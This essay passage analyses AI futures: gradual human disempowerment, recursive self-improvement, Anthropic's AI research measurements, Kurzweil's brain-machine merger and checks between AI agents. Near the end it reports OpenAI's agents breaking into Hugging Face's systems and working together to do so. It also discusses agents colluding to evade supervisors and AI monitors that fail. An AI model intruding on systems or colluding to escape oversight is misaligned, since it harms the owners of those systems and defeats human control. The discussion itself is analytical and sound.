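An example with invented numbers shows how a government's incentives could change. A democracy raises 100 billion crowns a year: 60 billion from taxes on wages, 10 billion from AI companies and 30 billion from everything else. The companies ask for priority access to cheap electricity for their data centres. Most voters object because this would raise household bills. If the government sides with the companies, strikes, emigration and tax evasion would cut its wage tax revenue by a fifth. If it sides with the voters, the companies would move a tenth of their taxable business abroad.

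Some years later, AI does most of the work. Wages now bring in 10 billion, and the AI companies bring in 60 billion. Both sides can still make the same threats.

| Billions of crowns a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 60 | 10 |
| Revenue from AI companies | 10 | 60 |
| Other revenue | 30 | 30 |
| Loss if the government defies the voters | 12 | 2 |
| Loss if the government defies the companies | 1 | 6 |

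At first, defying the voters costs the treasury twelve times as much as defying the companies, but afterwards it costs only a third as much. If w is the revenue from wages in billions, defying the voters costs 0.2w and defying the companies costs 0.1(70 − w), so the two losses are equal when w is about 23. No law changes when wage revenue falls below that level, and every citizen still has a vote.

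Votes still matter, because a government that loses an election loses office however much money it has. The example shows only that one reason for listening to voters, the need for their taxes, has shrunk to a sixth of its former size. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one with very large oil revenues, so strong institutions can evidently survive when a government relies less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff the ministries, the police and the army, and a state that ran on AI would not need them for that either.

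### How one loss speeds the others

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. In the invented country, the AI companies could spend some of their profits lobbying for rules that make it easier to replace staff. Wages would fall further and the government would depend even more on the companies. People with less money would also buy fewer newspapers and give less to unions and parties, so more of what they read would come from the companies' own systems. If those systems persuaded people that insisting on human judges or managers was backward, they might vote for the next round of replacement.

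The same links could work in people's favour. Voters who still control the state can tax AI and share out the money, and people with money can pay for newspapers and parties that represent them. So we can't predict which way the three areas will move just from knowing that they affect one another. The argument depends on competition to reduce people's power in them. One company might tell its AI to make it as powerful as possible, while a rival adds the condition that its managers must stay in charge. The first company has more options, so we might expect it to win, but its managers may then lose control of it.

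Nobody knows how much of a company's output it would take to keep people in charge, and a great deal depends on the amount. If it took a thousandth, a regulator could require it of every company and hardly anyone would notice, but if it took half, any country that required it would fall far behind the rest.

### Whether owners and voters would stop it

The researcher Tom Davidson accepts some of this in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, including the point about culture losing its brake. But he doubts that everyone would lose power. If human labour became worthless, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, adding more computers could quickly drive those wages down, and governments could tax whatever was left. But few people own much capital, so he expects power to end up with a small number of them. He guesses that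 extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as technically aligned AI disempowering all humans.

Davidson also thinks the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would foresee their loss of power. If alignment works, truthful superintelligent advisers could warn them when they are about to lose control. A gradual loss of power would also leave more time to respond than a coup would. The argument seems to need AI to stay slightly misaligned, and Davidson is not sure it could if millions of AI systems were working on alignment for years while people gradually lost power.

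However, ownership protects people less than it appears to. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on dividends has no other income if she loses her shares. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the King's name, but the King doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money. Similarly, a minister might only sign what an AI aligned to the ministry drafts. Good advice also doesn't end an arms race if each side's adviser correctly reports that the other side is still arming.

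Davidson himself sketches a version that he found more convincing than he expected. Hundreds of companies compete to sell AI products that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People who hand over more control get ahead of those who don't, and they adopt beliefs that make this seem admirable, for example that letting an AI make paperclips is as good a use of resources as any. People who see the problem use less AI because of it, so their share of the economy shrinks. The story is coherent, but it could only happen if most people ignored good evidence about their own interests for a long time.

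The British monarchy is an awkward example for the claim that people would lose power without noticing. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II fled after an invasion. Later kings gave up their powers more peacefully, but they knew what had happened to Charles and James.

### Jedlička's social singularity

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds conflict of this kind missing from the gradual scenarios. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he complains that their feedback loops only make matters worse, as if societies would slide towards disaster without reflecting on it or fighting back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the American screenwriters' union has demanded protection against AI. He notes that many of the people whom AI threatens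 are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

He also objects to the assumption that AI would spread much the same way everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has mostly left companies alone. If people lost influence in one of these places, the loss would not necessarily spread to the others, whereas Kulveit and colleagues warn of a global and permanent loss.

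Jedlička proposes separating two events that people usually treat as one. The technological singularity is a threshold in the development of AI. A social singularity is a break in social life caused by people expecting that threshold, and it can happen first. Ordinary protests don't count, because the reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Belief in the Singularity could instead lead people to prevent it.

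Not all of the reaction would slow AI down. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the technology, opposed by people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Some of the loyalty could be emotional. He describes a controlled study in which children became attached to robots within days and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away, although the robots could not speak.

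Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it does less to show that people would keep their power. The Luddites did not stop the power loom. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and AI would remove that need. People would therefore have to resist early, while they still had something to withhold, but many of them would not yet have lost much at that stage. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolts and expect AI-equipped security forces to contain them. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. He offers his historical cases as analogies and does not estimate how often such resistance has changed the course of a technology.

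### Jobs and adoption in 2026

If people were already losing their economic place to AI, the first signs should appear in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for them in the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026). They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

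A 19 per cent gap can open without any dismissals if companies hire fewer beginners, so it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these young workers lost their jobs. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That date is a reason for some caution about attributing them to AI, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year, and rising interest rates were already discouraging companies from hiring.

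Figures on how many firms use AI vary widely. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, in surveys between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks and 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months. Such plans have been fairly accurate before. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9 per cent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to adopt AI within six months, and that actual use by the end of June was in line with this. A chart in *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* shows that by August 2026 about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI.

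The trend in firms' use of AI is hard to read because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function. Using the old question, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put adoption at 11 per cent, weighting firms by how many people they employ, and said that it had slipped. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the new question and the same weighting, gives 32 per cent for November to January. The broader question probably explains most of the difference, since firms did not triple their use of AI in a few weeks.

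Use is also shallower than the adoption figures suggest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 per cent of the firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer business functions. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86 per cent of small businesses used AI but only 15 per cent had fully built it into their core operations. Of the owners who used it, 84 per cent said it had not changed the size of their workforce. The survey covered businesses that had been through Goldman Sachs's own training programme, so they are hardly typical.

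Executives expect AI to have a larger effect on jobs, though still a small one. The Japanese article *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (@IT, 2026) reports on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90 per cent said that AI had not affected employment at their firms in the previous three years. On average, they expected it to cut jobs by 0.7 per cent over the next three, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same question expected a small increase.

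These figures are consistent with both sides of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues predict a slow start, and their critics predict that people will adapt, so both would expect limited use, few job losses and some early trouble for beginners in 2026. The surveys also measure jobs and software use, whereas the argument is about influence. If a country lost half its jobs, its people could still keep control through taxes and elections. They could also lose control while keeping nearly all their jobs, if officials approved whatever an AI recommended. The share of national income and tax revenue that comes from wages would be better evidence, as would a record of how often people overrule the AI systems that advise them.

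### Comfortable people without a say

Whether the outcome passes the welfare test depends on how much power people lose. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic necessities. Relative disempowerment could pass the test for a long time, with people having better medicine and more leisure than anyone has now. Absolute disempowerment fails it and may end in extinction, because companies and states that don't need people can outbid them for land, energy and food.

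Both cases fail the power test if the loss is permanent. This can happen without any particular machine in charge, as long as institutions can override people and people can no longer correct them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes permanence in its definition, which requires that people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Permanent relative disempowerment is therefore neither a doomsday nor a benign shift in power. People could be well provided for, but they would depend on an economy they did not control. In the outcome Davidson considers more likely, a few people keep their power, and the outcome fails the test for everyone else, even if those few are generous.

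People would not fail the power test just by handing decisions to AI. Davidson thinks refusing to let well-aligned AI take over could be a grave mistake, and compares human control of the largest decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them. People who let an AI run their hospitals would pass the test as long as they could dismiss it. But after thirty years, when nobody alive had ever run a hospital, they might still have the legal right to dismiss the AI but no practical way to do it.

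## Altman's forecast of a gentle Singularity

Kulveit and colleagues fear slow change because people can get used to losing control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also expects people to get used to what AI does to their lives, but he finds this reassuring. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a short June 2025 essay, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. He thought living through it would feel "impressive but manageable". He also claimed that humanity had already passed the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Kahn (2025) reports in *Past the event horizon?* that people hotly debated this claim on social media.

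### Why change might feel gradual

Altman expects a gentle Singularity mainly because people get used to each advance. They were amazed when AI could write a good paragraph, and soon they were wondering when it would write a good novel. He also compares progress to an exponential curve, which looks vertical ahead and flat behind from any point on it. Someone in 2020 would hardly have believed what AI could do in 2025, but people who lived through those years mostly adapted as it improved.

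Altman expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families, playing games and swimming in lakes. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would grow rich fast enough that people could consider policies they could not consider before, and they would find new work, as they did after the industrial revolution. A subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of our jobs fake, and Altman hopes we would think the same of jobs a thousand years from now. He thinks people will always have one advantage over machines because people care about other people.

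Habit can make a change feel normal even if it turns out badly. People could, for example, get used to a government that no longer needed them. The industrial revolution took generations and still ruined many hand-loom weavers, so a faster change might be much harsher. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that the costs of such a transition may rise with its speed, as some economists think happened when Chinese imports displaced American factory work.

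Progress has also been less smooth than Altman described. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Altman still called the curve smooth when he wrote his essay 14 months later, which supports his point about habit.

### The predictions for 2025 to 2027

Altman wrote that 2025 had seen the arrival of AI agents capable of real cognitive work, and that writing computer code would never be the same. The evidence at the time was mixed. Cunningham and colleagues mention an influential study from that year in which AI made programmers less productive. Altman now looks right. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, accounts for 4.5 per cent of all public changes to code on GitHub, the main site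 where programmers share their work.

Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". This has happened in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and hundreds of manuscripts that an AI system produced in one batch. Many of those manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The report also lists candidate results, such as claimed refutations of a well-known conjecture about how hard some problems are to compute.

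Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because checking a proof takes little time, whereas testing a new drug means waiting for patients to get better or worse. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest where a computer can verify the answer, and they can imagine it solving old mathematical puzzles while messier subjects advance slowly. Altman hopes for cures as well as theorems, and the mathematical results are weaker evidence about cures.

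Altman predicts that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. That prediction is not yet due, but read literally it is easy to satisfy, because factory robots have done such tasks for decades. His larger argument depends on robots that can mine ore, drive trucks and run factories in order to build more robots. Soares fears these same robots because an AI that had them would no longer depend on people.

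All three predictions are about what AI can do, so Altman could be right about all of them and still be wrong that the change would be gentle.

### How quickly software could improve itself

Altman calls the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He writes that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different.

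Let software quality S equal the total research done so far, Q, raised to the power r, so that S = Q^r. AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computers, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research in a day. Then:

1. Doubling S requires multiplying Q by 2^(1/r), because raising 2^(1/r) to the power r gives 2.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it.
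3. The software doing that research now works twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Small differences in r have large effects. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 4 months | 6.3 years |
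| 1.0 | As long as the last | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. A country that votes every four years would hold one or two elections during those ten doublings if r were 1.2, and six if r were 0.8.

With r at 1.2, even infinitely many doublings would take only about nine years. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of growth hyperbolic and expect some limit to flatten it long before it reached infinity. Chalmers's speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the extreme case where research never gets harder. Altman's smooth exponential is the case where r is exactly 1. An exponential has no singularity, so the growth Altman describes doesn't match his title.

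#### Computers, people and money

The model's most important omission is computing power, which AI researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. With a fixed number of chips, software that was twice as good might spend much of its time waiting for experimental results.

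If doubling software quality multiplies research by only 2^a, where a is less than 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. Progress then speeds up only if r × a is greater than 1. If r is 1.2 and a is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress slows down instead of accelerating as it does in the first row of the table.

Other shortages could have the same effect. Good data might run out, or AI might still need people to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. AI might also improve only part of the process. If training a model takes two equally expensive steps and AI makes one free, the total cost halves once and then stops falling, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

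The model also leaves out growth in the number of chips, which speeds up progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on computing grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these increase effective computing about 11 times a year. So AI could keep improving quickly for some time even if it were poor at improving itself. But if spending kept growing at that rate, a budget of $1 billion would reach about $9.5 trillion within ten years, so investors could hardly sustain it for long.

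### What the evidence of 2026 shows about the loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They found that the loop would be strong enough if a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold Anthropic would have to get at least 15 per cent more research done just by switching to the newer model.

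Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent a point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, and a gain of 9 per cent a point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. The researchers think the engineers very probably overestimated the help they were getting, so the true figure may be lower. In the simple model, Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, and a gain of 9 per cent a point gives a value of about 0.56 for a. Each doubling would then take about a third longer than the last.

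This result is sensitive to its assumptions. They put r at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency instead grew tenfold each year, the highest estimate they list, the threshold would fall from 15 per cent to about 7, below their estimate of the actual gain. But research effort may have been growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. They also think the loop is getting stronger, and an average since early 2025 could hide a recent rise.

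AI's share of AI research has grown fast. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent. None of the work reached AL5.

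Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes two weaknesses that the company acknowledges, the lack of a standard method and the use of AI to rate AI's own work. The share of research that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic has run into it, because people now have more code than they can review.

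People may not remain the bottleneck for long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, cites a test in which AI has to reproduce the results of published research. Success rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic comparison, in which Mythos Preview made better decisions in AI research than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. Such judgement is one of the things AI research has most needed people for.

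In the spring of 2026, Anthropic did not think AI had doubled the company's overall rate of progress. It estimated that a doubling would require about ten times as much help from AI as it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, offering a guess that progress would already double if people worked about five times as fast. If that is right, either Anthropic was close to doubling its pace or, as Redwood suspects, its staff had overestimated how much Claude helped them.

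The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible: the trend stalls, AI multiplies what people can do while they still choose the direction, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic places itself in the second, which is closest to Altman's essay.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even if AI improves quickly in laboratories, it may change the rest of life slowly. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity, which changed a great deal, but over decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build useful products with it, and people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution and regulation to slow adoption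 further in fields where mistakes can kill people, such as medicine.

The 2026 surveys support them so far, since most firms that have adopted AI use it in only a few parts of their business. But AI companies don't have to wait for their customers. Within six months, Anthropic had Claude leading a quarter of its AI research, while hospitals and banks were still running trials. Slow adoption elsewhere limits the feedback loop mainly by reducing the money available for chips.

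Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI would become much better at programming, mathematics and improving its own algorithms, while the overall economy grew at about the same rate as before. Most people would find this change gentle. Meanwhile, the leading company, or its government, might acquire abilities far beyond anyone else's.

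### Altman's two conditions

Altman does not claim that a good outcome is automatic, and near the end of his essay he suggests two steps towards one. The first is to solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably act towards what people collectively want in the long term. His example of failure is the social media feed, which predicts very well what will keep someone scrolling but does not account for what that person would want on reflection. The next step is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

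Together these conditions come close to the welfare test and the power test, but the essay mostly describes what would happen if people met them. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Altman is trying to convince readers everything will be fine, when by default it will not be.

The order of the steps is also a problem. If the takeoff has started, companies are already selling increasingly capable systems to hundreds of millions of people before anyone has solved alignment. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety work at Anthropic received about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. The company calls this figure conservative because it classed work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Some safety research also depends more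 on people than on computing power. Even if a company solved alignment first, it would have a superintelligence to itself until it chose to share it.

Making AI cheap looks easier. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI system falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $15,000 in eight. But cheap access to last year's AI may not help much in, for instance, defending a computer network against someone who has this year's. Customers also don't control a service just because they can afford it, just as cheap electricity doesn't give a household a say in running the power station.

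### Who gains from the forecast

OpenAI is trying to build the superintelligence that Altman predicts, so he has an obvious interest in people believing the prediction. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues more broadly that forecasts of superintelligence help the people who make them. He says the forecasts justify enormous valuations for companies without steady profits, make those companies' leaders look like indispensable guardians, and draw attention away from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. He also argues that executives who say nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them, and that calling the technology inevitable presents their decision to build it as a fact of nature.

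The point about inevitability fits Altman's essay well. If humanity has already passed the event horizon, it is pointless to ask whether it should have. O'Sullivan also observes that since the mid-20th century, people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, and Good's forecast is one example. But a forecast that benefits the forecaster can still be true. Altman's prediction about novel insights served OpenAI's interests, and it came true within 18 months.

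O'Sullivan's account of OpenAI's history is more directly relevant to the power test. In November 2023 the company's board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour. Staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered to hire them all. Altman returned, and the directors who had opposed him left. The board had the formal authority to overrule him but could not use it. A company that controlled a superintelligence would be even harder to overrule.

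### Pacing the frontier

Altman ended his essay with the hope that humanity would "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 he said he was thinking about what would come next for the first time in more than a decade. The period stopped being uneventful that same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

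On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

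Technology executives disagreed about who should control the pace of AI development. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that Amodei called for government regulation, whereas Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Donald Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

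Altman's agreement in effect revises his forecast. In 2025 he expected the change to be manageable because people adapt to almost anything. By September 2026 he accepted that companies also had to control its speed, which brings back Vinge's objection that competition defeats restraint. Anthropic had conceded part of that objection in June. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thinks a pause by one laboratory alone would only change who was in the lead, so it proposed a system for slowing down that laboratories in several countries could verify.

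Verifying a slowdown would be difficult even with a company's cooperation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. A rival company or a foreign government trying to check on a slowdown would probably see less than METR did.

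## Proposals to merge with machines or live with them under common rules

A slowdown would give people more time, but they would still have to find a way to live with machines more capable than themselves. Most of the forecasts so far treat humans and machines as separate groups, one of which ends up controlling the other. Some writers think people could avoid this division by merging with the machines, sharing institutions with them, or trading with them under the same law.

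### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), expects people to become part of the superintelligence. He uses "Singularity" for the merger itself, which he has dated to around 2045 since his 2005 book on the subject. He expects it to happen in stages:

1. By 2029, AI has mastered language and common sense well enough to pass for a person in a text conversation.
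2. In the 2030s, people connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud.
3. By the time they do, the machine portion of each mind has thousands of times the capacity of the biological portion.
4. By 2045, people have extended their minds many millions of times over.

AI would then extend people rather than compete with them. Kurzweil told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that people would be able to shift their awareness between the brain and the cloud.

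Kurzweil bases the dates on his "law of accelerating returns", by which each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design. When he wrote the book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which fits his figure of a doubling roughly every 16 months. That record is impressive for computers, but it is weak evidence about connecting them to brains. To make that connection, Kurzweil relies on nanobots, which he describes in a quote in PC Gamer as molecule-sized robots that would enter the brain through its capillaries. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, objects that the link to the cloud would require breakthroughs in neuroscience that remain purely speculative. Nautilus criticizes Kurzweil for overlooking how often technology has run into dead ends.

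#### Brain implants in 2026

The brain implants of 2026 are medical devices. When a paralysed person tries to move or speak, electrodes in or on the brain pick up the signals, and a computer turns them into cursor movements, text or a synthetic voice. In 2023, two research groups reported decoding attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Other implants send signals the other way to restore some hearing or reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. These devices can change a patient's life, but they don't improve anyone's reasoning, and users still have to read or hear an AI's answers.

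The implant made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink has 1,024 electrodes, and the neocortex has about 16 billion neurons. Connecting one neuron in a thousand would take 16 million electrodes, or about 14 doublings. If the number of electrodes doubled every 16 months, the rate Kurzweil gives for computing, this would take almost 19 years, until around 2045 rather than the 2030s. Nanobots might avoid this limit, but nobody has yet shown that they can read and stimulate neurons in a living person.

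Kurzweil expects AI to match people by 2029 and the link between brains and machines to come some years later. Even if all his dates are right, people would have to get through the years in between without merging. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, everyone would die during those years.

#### Who would be doing the thinking

Once the machine portion of a mind had a thousand times the capacity of the brain, the brain would contribute about 0.1 per cent of the total. At a million times, its share would be equivalent to about half a minute in a year. Kurzweil is open about this, and the journalist Kathleen Miles reported from an earlier talk that he expects thinking to become predominantly nonbiological. But if a machine does nearly all the thinking, it is unclear whether the person has merged with it or was merely present while it took over.

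The biological part of a merged mind could do only a small share of the thinking and still have much of the control. The cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, contains most of the brain's neurons, but nobody thinks it makes our decisions. Similarly, the biological part might set the goals while the machine part worked out how to reach them. However, this would create the alignment problem within a single person, because the machine part would have to serve the biological part faithfully despite being far more capable.

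The difference in speed between brains and computers would make it harder to keep the human part of a merged mind involved in decisions. Kurzweil notes that neurons work at several hundred cycles a second and computers at several billion, so a machine would run through about ten million cycles while waiting for the brain to complete one. People who let the machine part decide without waiting would get more done, and competition would favour them for the same reason it favours banks that stop reading every loan application.

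People who merged with machines would also depend on whoever ran the computers. Sarosiek warns that access to people's neural data could let states or companies monitor their thoughts, or even rewrite their experience. A company that hosted 99.9 per cent of someone's mind could raise the price, change the software or end the service. Merger on those terms would fail the power test more badly than most kinds of dependence, because the company might control whether the customer could even consider leaving. Sarosiek also expects access to remain limited to a privileged few, giving them great advantages over everyone else.

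Sarosiek also raises a doubt about welfare. Kurzweil compares a mind to a picture file, which looks the same on a floppy disk as on a flash drive. Sarosiek replies that experience depends on a living body that can be harmed, so a digital copy would process information without anything mattering to it. Philosophers have not settled this. If she is right, a merged mind might become more capable while less and less of it could fare well or badly.

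### A society of people and agents

A merger would have to happen inside each person's head, but people already think with the help of things outside their heads, including other people. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that intelligence has always grown this way. The three, who belong to a Google research team, think the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong.

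Evans and colleagues describe the earlier leaps in intelligence as social. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then allowed knowledge to build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of this shared intelligence into institutions. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy, so the system was, in effect, more intelligent than he was.

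On this view, the next leap will come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single AI with many others in the afternoon. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

#### The debate inside a reasoning model

The evidence from AI itself comes from a study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers found that this reasoning is not only longer but also resembles a conversation between people with different views, who question one another, check claims and settle disagreements. They strengthened this conversational behaviour and concluded that it causes the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained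 the models to reason this way. The behaviour increases even when training rewards only correct answers.

This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that superintelligence would be plural in any sense that protects people, because the whole debate takes place inside one model that one company can own. A superintelligence that argued with itself before acting could still act as one party, and the evidence suggests that it could have the benefits of a society without needing anyone else.

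The historical examples have a similar weakness. Evans and colleagues draw on the major transitions in evolution, in which simpler living things combined into more complex ones. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live on their own. The Sumerian scribe is not reassuring either, because belonging to a system more intelligent than himself gave him no say in how the grain was distributed.

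#### Roles and mutual checks

Evans and colleagues do not expect a mixed society to govern itself. AI companies usually align a model by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. The three researchers compare this to a parent correcting a child, and think it cannot work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which agents would have defined roles with rules for each, like those of judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom. A courtroom works because these roles are well defined, whoever fills them.

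Evans and colleagues would also have AI systems check one another, with people in some of the oversight roles. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine whether the government's risk assessments were constitutional. They appeal to the founders of the United States, who wanted each branch of government to restrain the others, and say that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself.

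This would be much better than trusting one company's superintelligence, and it could satisfy the power test if people could replace any system that misused its role. It would also not require every agent to have perfect values, just as courts do not require perfect judges.

Checks only work if the parties checking one another don't make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI auditor misses 10 per cent of serious violations. Three auditors that make independent mistakes would all miss a given violation only 0.1 per cent of the time. If the three are copies of one model, they may all miss the same 10 per cent, in which case the second and third add nothing. A government would have this problem if it bought its auditor from the company it was auditing.

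Agents can also cooperate against the people who are supposed to control them. Evans and colleagues mention the danger of collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms, which they think human regulators with spreadsheets could not detect. Agents can gain from evading the same supervisor even if they are not copies of each other and have different goals. OpenAI's agents worked together when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which shows that having many agents is not a safeguard in itself.

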